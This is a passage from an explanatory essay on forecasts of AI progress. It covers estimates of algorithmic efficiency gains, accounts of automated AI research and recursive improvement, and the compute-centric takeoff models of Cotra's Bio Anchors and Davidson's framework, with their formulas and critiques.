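These figures are a bold extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million weights, and the LSTM runs stopped more than five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gains, but the totals could change a lot. The evidence that some gains grow with scale is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.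 A review by researchers at the University of Chicago, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, likewise found that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

### Why the published rates disagree

When the efficiency gain from a new method grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. A series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with no new ideas, would appear to grow about 63 per cent more efficient a year if compared with an LSTM. The same series would show no growth if compared with an ordinary transformer, because the mixture-of-experts design gives the same twofold efficiency gain at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that fast progress measured against an old method may not be evidence of progress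 beyond current models.

The size of the experiment has a similar effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, about half the usual estimate for language models. Patel and Han point out that many newer designs were meant for much larger models, where they keep training stable or make it feasible. Careful data selection probably matters less for larger models, since they can learn from good text even when it is mixed with a lot of mediocre text.

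Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on which tasks are measured. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a forecast posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3.5 a year for predicting text and answering general or scientific questions, but by a factor of more than 10 for mathematics and programming. Developers have put much effort into training data for particular tasks, and gains on those tasks may not carry over to others.

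At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each score on a general index with less training compute than any earlier model, and finds that the compute needed halved every two months. Part of this decline may come from distillation, in which a later model learns from the answers of a larger one, because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation cannot be the whole explanation, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

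Finally, leading companies have published little about training compute since 2024, and a trend line drawn through only a few models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, training would become 5^12, or about 240 million, times more efficient in a year.

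| Source | Performance held fixed | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Fairly easy question-answering tests, small models | 1.6 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on text, extrapolated to frontier models | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on text | 2.7 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Test scores, counting the cost of running a model | About 3 times |
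| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5 times |
| MIRI | Score on a general index | About 60 times |

Ho's best guess in 2026 was a gain of about 10 times a year, including training after the initial run on text, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. The evidence supports a gain of several times a year at the frontier better than it supports any single number.

### Ideas that need scale

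Ideas matter a great deal, but some help much more when a developer has a lot of compute, so a weaker version of the bitter lesson still holds. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny training run, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, while hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have improved 32-fold. In frontier models, the same ideas produced a gain in the thousands.

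The 46 per cent share for software is based on the assumption that the effects of better methods and more compute multiply. If A stands for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute, capability depends on A × T, and doubling A has the same effect as doubling T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts this with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling A then changes nothing, while doubling T raises capability to 400. In that case, AI researchers would gain little from better algorithms until someone built more data centres.

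Real progress lies between these cases. The paper suggests that developers may have found so many methods whose benefits grow with scale because they had been expanding compute for years and had good reason to look for them. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different methods. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from better data came in small models, so large compute savings do not always require large scale. Ho also observes that AI improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by designs that depend on scale.

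The transformer's gains, though, can't be cleanly divided between ideas and computing power. Among small models, an LSTM needed less than ten times as much compute to match a transformer, but at the scale reached by 2023 it would have needed hundreds of times as much to match even an early one. Most of that saving required both the idea and the scale, so the percentage credited to each depends on how you choose to count.

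## How did self-rewriting become automated AI research?

Human researchers found almost all the ideas behind the software gains of the past decade. If AI systems could do that work, AI could improve AI without any program rewriting itself. Several writers developed this version of the intelligence explosion between 2010 and 2024, and it gradually displaced seed AI.

### Whether hardware or software comes last

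In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg asked how much spare hardware would exist when somebody first built a human-level AI. They began with an argument from several AI researchers that cheap computers would overtake the human brain within a few decades and the software would follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060.

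Critics doubted that good hardware would lead to good software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of the pair's conference talk, Sandberg (2010) agreed that the link was weak in many fields. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much.

If hardware is the last obstacle to human-level AI, researchers will build the first one as soon as a computer is just powerful enough to run it, perhaps the largest supercomputer of the day. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so the intelligence explosion can at first go only as fast as hardware grows. If software is the last obstacle, and nobody works out how to write it until long after the hardware is good enough, the developers can run many copies at once, or much faster ones, and the explosion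 can be sudden. Sandberg concluded that an early intelligence explosion would start gently and a late one sharply, and that it was hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth.

In Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff", extra hardware mostly made a single mind faster. Shulman and Sandberg also treated it as a way to add workers. But Sandberg thought 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten, because some insights depend on earlier ones and nobody can build on an experiment before it ends. He gave this as a reason human progress on AI software was slow, but it applies equally to copies of an AI.

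### Improvement without a self

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) described recursive improvement without a self-rewriting agent. He pointed out that AI research and development (R&D) consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and that none of them requires a system that can do everything. If advances in AI can eventually automate any human task, they can also automate these, and each automated task speeds up work on the rest. AI technology as a whole then improves recursively, although one fixed program may just be building another.

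Drexler could cite early examples from 2017, in which programs searched for better network settings, rules for updating weights and building blocks for networks. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected that to continue for some time. Even so, narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas.

Drexler also thought automating AI research was easier than building a seed AI, because packing every research skill into one autonomous agent makes none of the skills simpler and adds the work of joining them together. Any AI able to improve itself could also do ordinary AI development, and its makers would have good reason to use it for that first. He therefore thought automated research could produce self-transforming agents but did not need them.

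Drexler's description of AI improvement as a research process has held up better than his expectation that specialised tools would do the work. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found that leading companies use their own best models to build better ones. The same general-purpose model may write code, filter training data and grade another model's answers. But it does so within a company's research process, much as Drexler described, and does not edit its own weights.

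Drexler said little about how developers would get AI systems to do original research. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested a way in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), where he imagined AI systems that could do everything people do to advance science and technology. He called this PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and said it could be one system or many working together.

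In principle, developers could train such an AI by letting it download papers and design experiments while a panel of people scored how much it was advancing science. Karnofsky thought this wildly impractical. He expected developers to train separate AIs for separate roles, often on examples of people doing the work, and then to train others as managers and judges. One AI might learn to recognise original papers and another to find errors. Developers could then use their verdicts to train a third to write papers that were original and correct.

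In Karnofsky's version, more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. Computers already helped with innovation in 2021, but they could not do all of it, so its pace still depended on the slowly growing human population. AI systems that could do all the work could also find cheaper ways to make more of themselves. Karnofsky thought such a system might edit its own mind, but he argued that being as good as people at making more such systems would be enough for explosive progress.

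Two months later, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky named what he considered the weakest part of the argument. AI might automate only 99 per cent of the work. A simple formula shows why that matters. If AI reduces the time for a fraction f of the work to nothing and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, automating 70 per cent of the work makes it about 3.3 times faster, automating 90 per cent makes it 10 times faster and automating 99 per cent makes it 100 times faster. Progress could therefore speed up enormously even if AI could not do the last 1 per cent, but only if that share did not grow. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which people keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work AI cannot yet do.

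### Automating one occupation

In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, narrowed the target for automation from all of science to the job of an AI researcher. He argued that AI research is easier to automate than, for example, biology, because it happens entirely on computers. An AI researcher reads the literature, thinks of ideas, writes experiments to test them, interprets the results and starts again. Some of the biggest breakthroughs were very simple. One was to add a layer's input to its output, so that the network computes f(x) + x instead of f(x).

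Aschenbrenner expected that by about 2027 a leading company would be able to run AI systems equivalent to 100 million human researchers. He thought these systems could probably make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year or less, improving efficiency at least 100,000-fold. They would only have to speed up a trend that human researchers had already set.

Aschenbrenner named the limited compute for experiments as the most important obstacle. He wrote that a million times as much research effort would not make progress a million times faster, because the automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than the human ones. He thought they could still make progress ten times faster by choosing experiments better, avoiding bugs and learning more from small runs. Some human researchers already get ten times as much as others out of the same compute. The tenfold figure is a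 judgement, and he had no measurement of how far extra thought can replace extra chips.

The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the leading labs produce most of the progress in frontier algorithms. Bradbury's explanation was that academics lack compute. Aschenbrenner replied that until recently most of them had not worked on language models, that they did not know the labs' unpublished methods, and that automated researchers would think much faster and share everything they learned. These are good reasons to think that academics are a poor guide to what automated researchers could do, but they don't settle how much of the academics' difficulty comes from a lack of compute.

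### The research loop, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new way of filtering its training text would improve its next model. If AI systems do the research, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The AI researchers propose the idea. They read earlier results and pick this change from the many they could test. Labour is scarce here, especially good judgement. Aschenbrenner tells of an intern at a leading lab who kept suggesting experiments, only to hear from a senior researcher that the results were predictable.
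2. They write the code for the filter and for the training runs that will test it. Labour is scarce again, but careful work at this step also saves compute. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with Aschenbrenner that most projects could use 3 to 10 times less compute if researchers avoided careless bugs and ran only the most informative experiments.
3. They run small experiments, training models of several sizes with and without the filter. Compute and waiting time are scarce. The amounts can be modest, since the original transformer trained on only eight chips for a few days.
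4. They read the results and judge whether the gain would survive in a far larger model. Labour is scarce if the small runs are a reliable guide. If they are not, the researchers need larger trial runs, and compute is scarce once more.
5. The company trains its next model, using the filter along with many other changes. This takes a great deal of compute and can take three months or more. Good data may also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support the present pace of progress beyond 2028.
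6. The company runs many copies of the new model as researchers. The scarce input is inference compute. The copies do not need to learn the job one by one, since whatever the company teaches the model is available to all of them.

More AI labour speeds up the thinking, coding and analysis directly, but it speeds up the experiments and the large training run only indirectly, by making them fewer, smaller or more efficient. Aschenbrenner suggests that if automated researchers raised efficiency 100,000-fold, the company could give up a factor of ten of that gain to finish a training run in days. Developers can also skip step 5 for improvements that do not need a new model, and upgrade the copies already at work.

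There is some evidence that AI can ease the shortages at steps 1 and 5. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems were better than human experts, at least in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. It also points out that models can now learn from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers. AI research suits this well because an agent can change a training program and measure whether the result is better, whereas in biology it might have to wait for a slow and expensive laboratory test.

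Chan and colleagues, who include academics and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, describe an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they become better and faster at AI R&D, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the same loop with the stock of chips held fixed and AI in place of every human researcher, so any acceleration has to come from better software.

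Better software can enlarge the workforce in two ways. If it halves the compute a model needs for a given job, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If it makes training more efficient, the same compute can produce a more capable model, so each copy does better work. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI does all the research, efficiency gains at today's pace would enlarge the workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

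Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow the loop. Further improvements may become harder to find, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. Compute for experiments and data for training may run short. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time no matter how many researchers there are. The group thinks the loop could overcome all four, but calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

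### From chips to researchers

The size of an AI workforce depends on three quantities. Let F be the inference compute available each day, c the compute needed to generate one token, and t the number of tokens an AI uses to do what a human researcher does in a working day. The number of researcher-equivalents is then

N = F / (c × t)

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates OpenAI's daily compute for generating tokens (F) at about 10^25 FLOP and GPT-5's compute per token (c) at 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. At 500 billion FLOP per token, OpenAI could generate 20 trillion tokens a day.

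The value of t is much harder to pin down. Epoch AI first compares tokens with human thought. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks about 240,000 tokens' worth of words in eight hours. The alternative is to count the tokens a model uses on a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and multiply by eight. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on such tasks, which gives a far larger t and a smaller workforce. Chan and colleagues use a similar method, based on a set of AI research problems on which models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. They take OpenAI's capacity to be about 10^13 tokens a day, so

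10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in t either way, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

| Estimate | Tokens available each day | Tokens per worker per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, forecast for about 2027 | 12 trillion, after setting half aside for experiments | 144,000, working day and night | About 100 million |
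| Epoch AI, from the speed of thought | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, from completed tasks | 19 trillion | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |

Epoch AI combined its two methods into a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older approach divides the available compute by a guess at the human brain's computing speed, about 10^15 FLOP a second, and gives only about 100,000 workers for OpenAI.

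Epoch AI's figure covers only tasks that AI could already do. Chan and colleagues' figure refers to top researchers, but they assume that future AI systems will reach expert level and cost about as much to run as today's. They also assume that one developer uses all its inference compute for research, leaving none for customers. The token count may also be too low, because it comes from models that could not yet match experts over a full working day.

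If an expert-level system cost ten times as much per token and needed ten times as many tokens, the estimate of 20 million would fall to 200,000, still far more than the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. The prediction of a very large workforce therefore holds even if the cost estimate is badly wrong, but it is much more sensitive to the assumption about quality. Chan and colleagues accept that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

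Copies are so plentiful because training a model takes far more compute than running it. Each token takes about three times as much arithmetic in training as in use, so the compute that trained the earlier example model on 10 trillion tokens could generate 30 trillion. At 500,000 tokens a day, that is 60 million days of research, or about 240,000 working years. Even a developer that spends its whole budget on training will have a large overhang of compute for running copies when training ends. Shulman and Sandberg had expected such an overhang only if software was the last requirement for AI to be met.

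A company can also trade copies for speed. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate that a company could replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times faster. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times faster would replace 125 copies. This partly answers Sandberg's worry about insights that have to come one after another, though it wouldn't shorten an experiment that takes a week.

The number of experiments does not grow with the number of copies. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 850,000 H100 chips for research and development at the end of 2025. Shared among 5,000 human researchers, that would be 170 chips each. Twenty million AI researchers would each get about one hour a day on one chip. They would have to think much more per experiment, and later models of the loop differ mainly in how much that would help.

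### What survived from seed AI

Automated AI research is still strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's terms, because better training methods produce more intelligent models, which then search for better methods. But the model that benefits is usually a successor to the one that found the method.

The new version does not need readable code, because an AI researcher, like a human one, only has to measure whether a new model is better. Each measurement takes chip time, whereas trials in "Hard Takeoff" took almost no resources.

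The intelligence explosion is now described as the work of a large workforce of AIs instead of a single AI that rewrites itself, which brings the idea closer to Hanson's side of the debate. Millions of copies inside one company might supply the thousands of small insights that Hanson thought Engelbart's team lacked, and any copy could use what another had learned without waiting for it to spread through the wider economy.

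## How do the compute-centric models of 2020 and 2023 work?

Two researchers at Open Philanthropy tried to estimate from the growth of computing power when AI's role in its own development would begin to matter, and how fast progress would then be. Ajeya Cotra forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Tom Davidson then extended the forecast by letting AI speed up the growth of its own inputs.

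### Bio Anchors

Cotra's report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually known as Bio Anchors, begins with the compute developers would need to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, even if nobody could afford that much. There was no way to measure this amount, so Cotra estimated it by comparison with six biological quantities, the anchors.

Three of the anchors start from the human brain. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would use about 10^16 FLOP for each second of thinking at human speed, ten times her central estimate for the brain. It would have about 3 × 10^14 weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training compute is then

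C = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the compute per second of thinking and P is the number of weights. K and α come from evidence on how much training data larger networks need, so K × P^α is the number of training examples. H, the effective horizon length, is how many seconds of thinking go into each example before the result shows whether the model did well.

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that learns to answer customer service calls can get feedback after a few words, or a few minutes at most. A model that learns to plan like a person might have to think for months before anyone could tell whether the plan was good. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible. (This is not the same as METR's time horizon.)

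Suppose training takes 10^15 examples. With a horizon of one second, the formula gives 10^16 × 1 × 10^15, or 10^31 FLOP. With a horizon of 10^7 seconds, nearly four months, it gives 10^38 FLOP. Cotra's median estimates for the three brain-based anchors range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon.

The other three anchors are the compute a human brain uses as a person grows up, the compute that all animal brains used over the course of evolution, and the compute needed to train a network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes. Cotra gave each anchor a probability and combined them into a single distribution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that this distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

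The rest of the calculation estimates when developers could first afford enough compute to train transformative AI. Better algorithms lower the requirement each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets raise the amount that developers can afford. Cotra assumed that the compute requirement and the price of computing would each halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly to about $200 billion and then grow by 3 per cent a year. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra found a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* records that Cotra's own median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in August 2022.

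Bio Anchors uses fixed forecasts for its growth rates, so they would stay the same even if AI were already doing half of all AI research. It therefore does not model an intelligence explosion.

### Davidson's question

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) kept Cotra's distribution of compute requirements and added the feedback missing from her model. It defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any work that people do with their brains or could do remotely, so it includes a plumber diagnosing a leak but not turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020.

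"Readily" means that organisations could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they made it a priority. Automation also requires enough compute for AI to replace everyone who does the task. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated email only when it can write more than a billion equally useful ones a day, as the full *Takeoff speeds report* explains.

Davidson calls the 20 per cent starting point fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5 per cent through one success such as self-driving cars, and at 50 per cent it might already be transforming the world. About half of the world's $100 trillion annual output went to labour, so AI that could do 20 per cent of the work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. The end point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do almost every cognitive task as well as a human professional, with enough copies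 to take over all such work.

Progress towards that point depends on the effective compute in the largest training run. Davidson splits the physical part of it into the price of computing and the budget:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The length of a takeoff is then roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap, is how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks.

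### How wide is the gap?

Davidson's best guess was 10^36 FLOP for AGI and 10^32 FLOP for the 20 per cent level, both with 2020 algorithms. This makes the gap four orders of magnitude, but he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. He weighed several kinds of weak evidence:

- **Existing models.** The largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Davidson doubted that even 300 times as much, or 10^27, would be enough for the 20 per cent level. If AGI takes 10^36, the gap must be less than nine orders of magnitude.
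- **Progress between models.** GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that it might take two more improvements of that size to cross the gap, and 300 × 300 is about five orders of magnitude.
- **Brain size.** Among people, a 10 per cent larger brain goes with about five more IQ points. A tenfold increase amounts to about 24 such steps, or 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A network ten times larger needs perhaps 100 times the training compute, so this suggests two orders of magnitude.
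- **Horizon length.** If training on ten-second examples is enough for 20 per cent of tasks but the hardest ones need examples a month long, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.
- **The trouble of partial automation.** If companies find it hard to hand over only part of a job, AI may have to be nearly able to do the whole job before it can readily do any of it. That would make the gap smaller.

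As Davidson says, the IQ argument extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond the range of human brains. It also doesn't account for AI's uneven abilities, since an AI may automate many tasks while remaining far below human level at others. The four orders of magnitude are a compromise between arguments whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Eight years with human researchers alone

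Davidson first calculated the speed as if nobody used AI to improve AI. He expected investors and governments to "wake up" to AI's economic potential once it could do about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks, and then to spend much more on it.

For software and hardware, he used a semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress depends on research and becomes harder as it goes on. If R is all the research effort on software so far and Q is the same for hardware, then

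software ∝ R^1.25
FLOP per dollar ∝ Q^5

Each doubling of R therefore gives 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, and each doubling of Q gives five doublings of computing per dollar. The exponent 1.25 is r, which largely determines whether software progress can keep accelerating by itself. Davidson expected R to grow by 25 per cent a year after the wake-up, so software efficiency would grow by 1.25 × 25, or about 31 per cent a year.

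Hardware has the larger exponent but responds slowly to new money. Q had been growing at about 5 per cent a year. If yearly spending on hardware research suddenly starts growing at 17 per cent, Q takes about eight years to reach 10 per cent growth, because the new money is at first small compared with everything spent before. Computing per dollar would double about every three years at first, and faster later.

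The rest of the growth comes from spending. Davidson expected total spending on AI chips to double every three years or so. The share of the world's chips working on the largest training run would also rise steeply until it reached a limit. In log points a year, the contributions just after the wake-up are

0.22 (chip spending) + 0.23 (hardware) + 0.31 (software) + 0.72 (rising share) = 1.48

Dividing by ln 10, or 2.30, gives 0.64 orders of magnitude a year. Once the share stops rising, only 0.33 remains. Hardware progress speeds up along the way, and Davidson used rounded figures of 0.7 and 0.4. (He also describes the share as tripling every year, which would be faster than 0.72 log points.)

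If the rising share covers one order of magnitude, the other inputs have to cover three, which takes about 7.5 years at 0.4 a year. On average, effective compute grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so

4 / 0.5 = 8 years

### What AI adds

The Full Takeoff Model, a computer simulation that Epoch AI programmed for Davidson, replaces this simple division. It moves forward in small steps of time:

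1. It multiplies software, FLOP per dollar and spending to find the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. It converts that into the share of tasks AI can do, and checks whether there is enough compute to run the copies.
3. It combines the work of people, AI and equipment to find how much research and other production gets done.
4. It updates software, hardware and spending, and begins again.

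In the third step, tasks are imperfect substitutes. Extra work on one task can partly make up for too little work on another, but never completely. Economists describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. If x is the amount of work done on each task, output is

Y = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ means that neglected tasks hold the others back. Davidson's best guess was −0.5. The elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another, is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), or about 0.67 when ρ is −0.5.

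Suppose people spread one unit of labour evenly over all tasks, so that Y = 1. AI then takes over a fraction f of the tasks. If AI only matches what people did before, people can move to the remaining tasks and do 1/(1 − f) times as much on each. AI does the same on its own tasks, and total output rises by that factor. If there are unlimited copies of the AI, its tasks stop holding anything back, and their terms in the formula shrink to zero. What remains is

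Y = [(1 − f) × (1/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − f)^(1 − 1/ρ)

With ρ = −0.5 the exponent is 3, which gives these results:

| Tasks automated | Output if AI only matches people | Output with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50 per cent | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75 per cent | 4 times | 64 times |

Amdahl's law, which gave the factor 1/(1 − f) for Karnofsky's argument, is the extreme case in which ρ goes to minus infinity and extra work on one task cannot make up for too little on another. Abundant AI labour helps much more under Davidson's assumption than under Amdahl's law, but the last human tasks still matter, since halving the remaining human share from 50 to 25 per cent raises the ceiling eightfold.

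Davidson also assumed that only equipment can do some tasks. Under this assumption, even unlimited AGIs could raise world output only about sixfold without more equipment, and hardware research only about 100-fold. He called these limits a wild guess. In software research, the equipment is the compute for experiments, and one of the main disputes about the intelligence explosion is how tightly that compute would limit automated researchers.

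AI research may also be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20 per cent of all cognitive tasks, it might do 40 per cent of those in AI research, so progress would already be faster when the takeoff officially begins.

### From twelve years to three

Without automation, the full model gives a takeoff of about 12 years instead of eight, because it includes frictions that the simple division leaves out. For example, new chip designs take time to reach production, and ten researchers get less than ten times as much done as one. Automation cuts the 12 years to about five, because AI accelerates software and hardware research and the economic growth it causes pays for larger training runs.

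These five years come from a single best guess for every input. To allow for uncertainty, Davidson ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range. He linked some of the draws, so that a low requirement for AGI tended to go with a narrow gap. He also threw out combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or 5 per cent of AI research. This removed combinations of a low requirement and a wide gap, so the median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff fell to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened the median takeoff to about three years.

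| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple division, human researchers only | 8 years |
| Full model, human researchers only | About 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation, best guesses | About 5 years |
| Median of the simulations | 2.9 years |
| Shortest tenth of the simulations | 0.8 years or less |
| Longest tenth of the simulations | 12.5 years or more |

People often quote the three-year figure without the range, but the range matters more because the simulated time at the 90th percentile is about 16 times that at the 10th.

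Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Bio Anchors with the same training requirements. Most of the difference comes from AI's help with research, and some comes from higher spending. Davidson also assumed developers could make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished model think for longer. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. In the best-guess case, this assumption brings AGI forward by about five years.

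### Why a smooth takeoff can be short

Nothing in the model jumps. A little more effective compute always gives a slightly more capable AI, but the growth of effective compute can become very steep. The median doubling times in the simulations show the acceleration:

| Years before full automation | Software doubles in | FLOP per dollar doubles in | World output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
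| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

Davidson warns that the figures for world output are too fast, since the model ignores the time that businesses need to adopt AI.

Takeoffs of less than a year mostly happen when the gap is narrow and the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. A developer can then cross much of the gap by buying or renting more chips, without waiting for better ones. If the gap is one order of magnitude, crossing it takes about 17 months at a growth rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. If automation speeds this up about 2.5-fold, as in the best-guess case, it takes about seven months. AI may also have taken over much of AI research before the gap begins, which would shorten the time further.

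Davidson's model undercuts the old choice between a gradual takeoff and a sudden one. Many combinations of inputs give a takeoff of several years, because human spending, the difficulty of further research and the tasks still left to humans all affect the pace. Yudkowsky, in his "keyhole" argument against a soft takeoff, had assumed that a self-improving AI would almost certainly fizzle or explode. Davidson presents the model as a quantified version of Yudkowsky's 2013 argument. But Davidson also expected less than a year to pass between AGI and AI far beyond human ability, because AGIs would multiply the labour available for software research at least tenfold.

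### The model's limits and the case for a longer takeoff

Davidson lists several things the model leaves out. It has no separate input for training data or for the environments in which AI systems practise tasks. If these take a long time to create, the takeoff will also take a long time. In the model, developers deploy AI as soon as they have trained it, and people whose tasks are automated move to other tasks at once. Davidson chose the rule that investment surges at 6 per cent automation and did not derive it from a theory of investors' incentives.

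The model takes from Bio Anchors the deeper assumption that enough compute would have produced AGI even with the algorithms of 2020. It therefore treats every later idea as a way to save compute, and leaves out the possibility of a new kind of AI that older methods could not match with any amount of training. That possibility was central to Yudkowsky's rejection of Bio Anchors. The formula for effective compute also multiplies software by hardware as if the two were independent, although Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

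Davidson used his judgement to adjust his forecast for these gaps. He lengthened most takeoffs by about 30 per cent to allow for delays and the work of gathering data, and added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI's abilities might jump. His median stayed at three years, but his range from the 10th to the 90th percentile widened to 0.3 to 20 years.

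Davidson also set out the best case he could find for a slow takeoff. Models trained on short examples might earn trillions of dollars and still fail at the hardest tasks, which would need vastly more compute. Chip factories are complex and hard to expand, and new researchers take years to become useful. In chess, Go and draughts, AI took decades to get from the level of weak human players to that of the best. Davidson answers that those projects had less money and no help from AI, and that the range of ability among human professionals is narrower than the range from amateurs to champions. His replies make the games weaker evidence for a slow takeoff, but they are still some evidence for it.

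Other critics tested the model's inputs. One reviewer focused on how much researchers hinder one another as their number grows. In the model, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their yearly progress by 2^λ. With λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers achieve about 1.6 times as much, but with λ = 0.1 they achieve only 1.07 times as much. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation by about five years when the other inputs were kept at Davidson's best guesses. A value of 0.1 implies that extra researchers are almost useless, which is hard to reconcile with companies competing to hire them. But nobody has observed how λ changes when a research team grows to millions of AI copies.

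A second critic found a hidden assumption in the program. The code calculates the compute needed for every level of automation from only two numbers, the requirement for AGI and the width of the gap. If new evidence showed that the hardest tasks need 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, while the 20 per cent level stayed at 10^32, the code would lower the compute needed for 5 per cent automation about 12-fold, even though nothing about the easy tasks had changed. Investors in the model would then respond to AI about two and a half years earlier.

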